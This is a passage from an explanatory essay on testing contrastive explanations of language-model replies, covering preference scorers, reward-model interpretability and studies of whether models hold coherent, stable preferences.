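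The strongest reading, in which "because" gives the model's motive, stops making sense when the edit leads to a *more* preferable reply, which Wei and colleagues also allow. It would mean that the model gave its reply because a different prompt would have led to a better one, which is no reason to give it. Read as a conditional, the explanation is just as informative in this case.

### A good answer to a different question

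As with the play dough and the balanced diet, SteamSHP scores the new reply as an answer to the original request. The pasta recipe scores low mainly because the request was for rice, and the recipe's quality has little to do with it. The user learns only that a reply about pasta is a worse answer to that request than a reply about rice.

Scoring both replies under the original prompt makes sense if the edit doesn't change what the user is asking for. If CELL removes "please" from a request for a rice recipe and the new reply leaves out the cooking time, both replies still answer the same request, so the new reply's lower score may reflect a real loss of quality.

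To tell these cases apart, one can score both replies under both prompts. For the recipes, the scorer's probabilities might be as follows:

| Prompt given to the scorer | Rice recipe preferred | Pasta recipe preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Request for rice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Request for pasta | 0.20 | 0.80 |

CELL uses only the first row, which gives the score of 0.60. The second row shows that each recipe is the better answer to its own prompt, so the edit may have changed only the topic. This check needs no further calls to the explained model, but it is crude, because even a bad pasta recipe would probably beat a rice recipe when someone asks for pasta.

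Detecting a smaller loss of quality requires scoring each reply only under its own prompt. Unfortunately, one can't simply subtract the two scores. Many preference models give each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a number r(x, y), called a reward, and compute

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to the pasta question wouldn't change these probabilities, because the 5 cancels out. Human choices between replies to the same prompt therefore can't determine whether a rice recipe with a reward of 3 is better than a pasta recipe with a reward of 2.

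One solution is to compare each reply with other answers to the same prompt. A second language model could answer each request 20 times, and the scorer could be used to count how many of these answers are worse than the explained model's reply. If the rice recipe beats 14 of the 20 answers to its prompt and the pasta recipe beats 13, the quality has hardly changed. If the pasta recipe beats only 4, the edit probably made the model answer worse, unless the second model is especially good at pasta recipes. This procedure needs only pairwise comparisons, so it also works with SteamSHP.

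### Searching for a low score

The average preference scores of 0.31 to 0.35 in the experiments with Llama 3.1 are hard to interpret without a comparison, because the searches looked for edits that would lower preference.

Suppose the scores of random edits are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that half of the edits make the reply better and half make it worse. In its first round on a twelve-word prompt, m-CELL tests twelve edits and picks the one with the highest score, meaning the least preferable reply. The highest of twelve such scores averages 0.33, which is about what Luss and colleagues found. The chosen edits would really make the replies worse, but the original replies would be no better on average than what similar prompts usually produce.

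Luss and colleagues don't report the scores of random edits. The closest substitute is their searches for contradictions, which didn't target preference but still lowered it about two thirds as much as the searches that did. Those edits weren't random either, and replies that contradict the original may also tend to be worse answers to the original question.

A better control would use the same prompts and infiller, but replace one randomly chosen piece of each prompt and keep the edit whatever its score. If these edits scored 0.20 on average, the search would have added only 0.11 to 0.15. The random edits should also be scored under their own prompts, because many would change the topic and lose for that reason alone.

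### What the scorer favors

A user who wants to know why the pasta recipe scored badly is asking about the scorer, and contrastive edits can help answer that question too. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) applied them to *reward models*, which are preference models that give each reply a reward. These models are important in training chatbots because developers use the rewards to adjust what the chatbot writes.

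Jiang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and edit the replies. In each pair, the reward model has chosen one reply and rejected the other. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness or clarity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and then rewrites the chosen reply to be worse on that attribute or the rejected reply to be better. If a rewrite reverses the reward model's choice, the attribute may have influenced that choice.

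Comparing replies to the same prompt avoids the main problem with CELL's preference score. A reward model also needs no separate scorer. It prefers one reply to another if it gives that reply a higher reward, so an edit that reverses the ranking directly shows something about what the model prefers.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o make 15 random rewrites of each reply. They counted how often at least one of the 15 reversed the choice, averaged over three small open reward models. The first two collections come from Anthropic's data, and HelpSteer2 has much longer replies:

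| Collection | Chosen reply loses, targeted (%) | Chosen reply loses, random (%) | Rejected reply wins, targeted (%) | Rejected reply wins, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76 | 64 | 85 | 38 |
| Helpfulness | 81 | 84 | 98 | 23 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83 | 86 | 39 | 5 |

Random rewrites made a chosen reply lose about as often as targeted ones did, but they made a rejected reply win much less often. CELL edits prompts instead of replies, so the numbers don't carry over, but it also searches for edits that make a reply less preferable, which is the easier direction. Edits that make a reply *more* preferable would be more impressive, and comparing them with random edits would be more informative.

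The explanations revealed some reasonable preferences. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data, and its choices on that data depended most on attributes such as harmlessness and whether the reply avoided answering. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that their method works.

This model also showed some strange preferences. One prompt was about betting on dog fights, and the model correctly preferred a reply that avoided the question. But its reward for that reply went up when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or false information. Adding details about how to identify a winning dog raised the reward of the rejected reply, in one case above that of the chosen one. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, also favored some disrespectful rewrites.

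Two reward models can also make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, both preferred a reply that refused to give out private information about a phone number. One model changed its choice when a rewrite made the refusal less relevant or less assertive. The other changed its choice only for the rewrites aimed at sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues consider the second model's preference more trustworthy, although a single pair of replies can't show how the models differ in general.

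The rewrites changed the replies substantially, which makes it harder to attribute their effect to a single attribute. On the two collections with short replies, the edit distance was over 0.6, so a rewrite meant to make a reply less clear could easily have changed its tone or content too.

The same idea could show what a low score from CELL means. The user would keep the request for rice and replace "pasta" with "rice" in the second recipe, changing the cooking instructions only where necessary. If the two recipes now score about the same, the gap came from the topic. If the edited recipe still scores lower, the user could make it shorter, clearer or more polite to find out what lowers its SteamSHP score.

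### Evidence that models have preferences of their own

Language models don't come with a reward for each of their replies, so we have to infer their preferences from choices. A choice is evidence of a preference only if it is between the same options under the same prompt. CELL instead changes the prompt and compares the replies.

The model should also choose the same option when that option's position or label changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and argues that a model whose choice flips when the labels change from "a/b" to "x/y" is only responding to the form of the question. Finally, the model's choices should be consistent with each other. If it prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a horse, it should prefer the car to the horse.

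Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of structure in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

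They then tested whether a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it, could account for the choices. Since the choices vary, each outcome has a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the model should choose *x* in Φ(1), or 84 percent, of cases. The larger the model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices that had not been used to fit them.

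A cycle occurs when a model prefers a car to a boat, the boat to a horse, and the horse to the car. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. This rules out random choices, but the choices could still be superficial, since a model that always picked the longer description would also have no cycles.

The tests with reworded questions make such simple rules less plausible. The utilities of GPT-4o and of GPT-4o-mini remained strongly correlated across versions when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels or put the questions after a long software task. But a correlation over many outcomes can be high even if close choices often flip, because outcomes as far apart as an asteroid impact and a kayak will be ranked the same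 way under nearly any wording.

Close choices also depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. A slight bias towards "A", too weak to matter when one option is clearly better, would explain both findings equally well.

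### A neutral option

Some of the inferred preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using either a four-point scale with no midpoint or a five-point scale that included "No preference". On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

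This shows that the ranking depends on the question format, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive comparisons, so "No preference" may just reflect that training. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

Changing the options to ten American lives or nine Japanese lives, while keeping the neutral answer, could help to decide between these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should save the ten Americans, while one with the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues estimated should save the nine Japanese. If the model still answers "No preference", it is probably avoiding the comparison.

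Khan and colleagues also found instability in other areas. They gave five models 180 survey questions on social and political opinions, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another experiment, the models rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role, for example from hiring manager to career coach. Asking for reasons is more than a superficial change, though, because people also sometimes change their minds when they have to justify a choice.

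### Improving one of the options

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail on new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by editing the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Ajayi and colleagues started from outcomes in the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For an outcome about a new hospital, the seven versions might range from a clinic that opens one day a week to a large hospital with every specialty. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the versions, and Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of these seven-version "ladders". They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each and in both orders.

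A ladder passes the test against a statement if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for three models of different sizes, with and without reasoning before the answer, were as follows:

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped in every case, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size.

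The results sound much worse than a cycle rate below 1 percent, but this test is much stricter because each ladder has six steps and a slight dip at any of them counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 54 percent would mean a dip at about one step in ten, and 74 percent would mean one in twenty. But a model passes automatically if it chooses every version, or none of them, over the fixed statement. The pass rates therefore show that many of a model's choices change in the wrong direction when an option improves, but not what share of its preferences are incoherent.

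Other results are also mixed. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.83 to 0.93, and for the four larger models, the correlation between differently worded questions was 0.84 to 0.88. The rankings were stable, though the models may have learned them from critics. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between risky options were highly consistent with one another, but distinguished this consistency from ignoring irrelevant features.

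Such features can have a large effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict, described in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose the same option in 4.3 percent of runs with one description and 68.8 percent with the other. It makes little sense to describe a model's preference in a choice like this without mentioning the wording.

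Models can also be inconsistent about value when they judge on someone else's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models estimated in dollars how much a person with stated preferences would value flights, apartments and hotels. Their answers about single items often disagreed with their answers about pairs of offers.

### From outcomes to replies

Even a stable preference for kayaks over horses would not show that a model picks its replies by preference. The closest evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues compared the answers with utilities inferred from forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Luss and colleagues explained with CELL, did so 36.6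 percent of the time. Both the utility and the answer may just reflect which painting is most famous.

Prompt edits that changed only the options could test the connection more directly. For the choice between money and a car, the experimenter would look for the sum at which GPT-4o switches its answer. That sum lies between $1,000 and $10,000, and halving this interval five times would narrow it to less than $300. With ten runs for each order of the options, this takes 100 calls. The experimenter would then repeat the search with a differently worded question. If the model switches at $3,000 with one wording and at $8,000 with another, it has no fixed exchange rate between money and cars. The experimenter should also check a few sums outside the interval, because the results on ladders suggest that the choice may switch back.

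For an explanation from CELL, the options are the original reply and the contrastive reply. A user whose chatbot advised against the job could send it the original question with both replies and ask which is the better answer, 20 times in each order. If the chatbot usually chose the contrastive reply, it would be hard to argue that it advised against the job because it preferred that advice. If it usually chose the original reply, it might only be picking the one that fits the question, as SteamSHP does.

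A stronger test would check whether the chatbot's choices and advice change together. The user would collect several edits to the question, some of which change the advice from no to yes, and ask the chatbot to choose between a yes reply and a no reply for each edited question. If the advice changes but the choices stay the same, the chatbot's expressed preference does not determine its advice. If they change together over many edits, the claim about its preferences becomes more plausible, although the facts in the question might be changing both independently.
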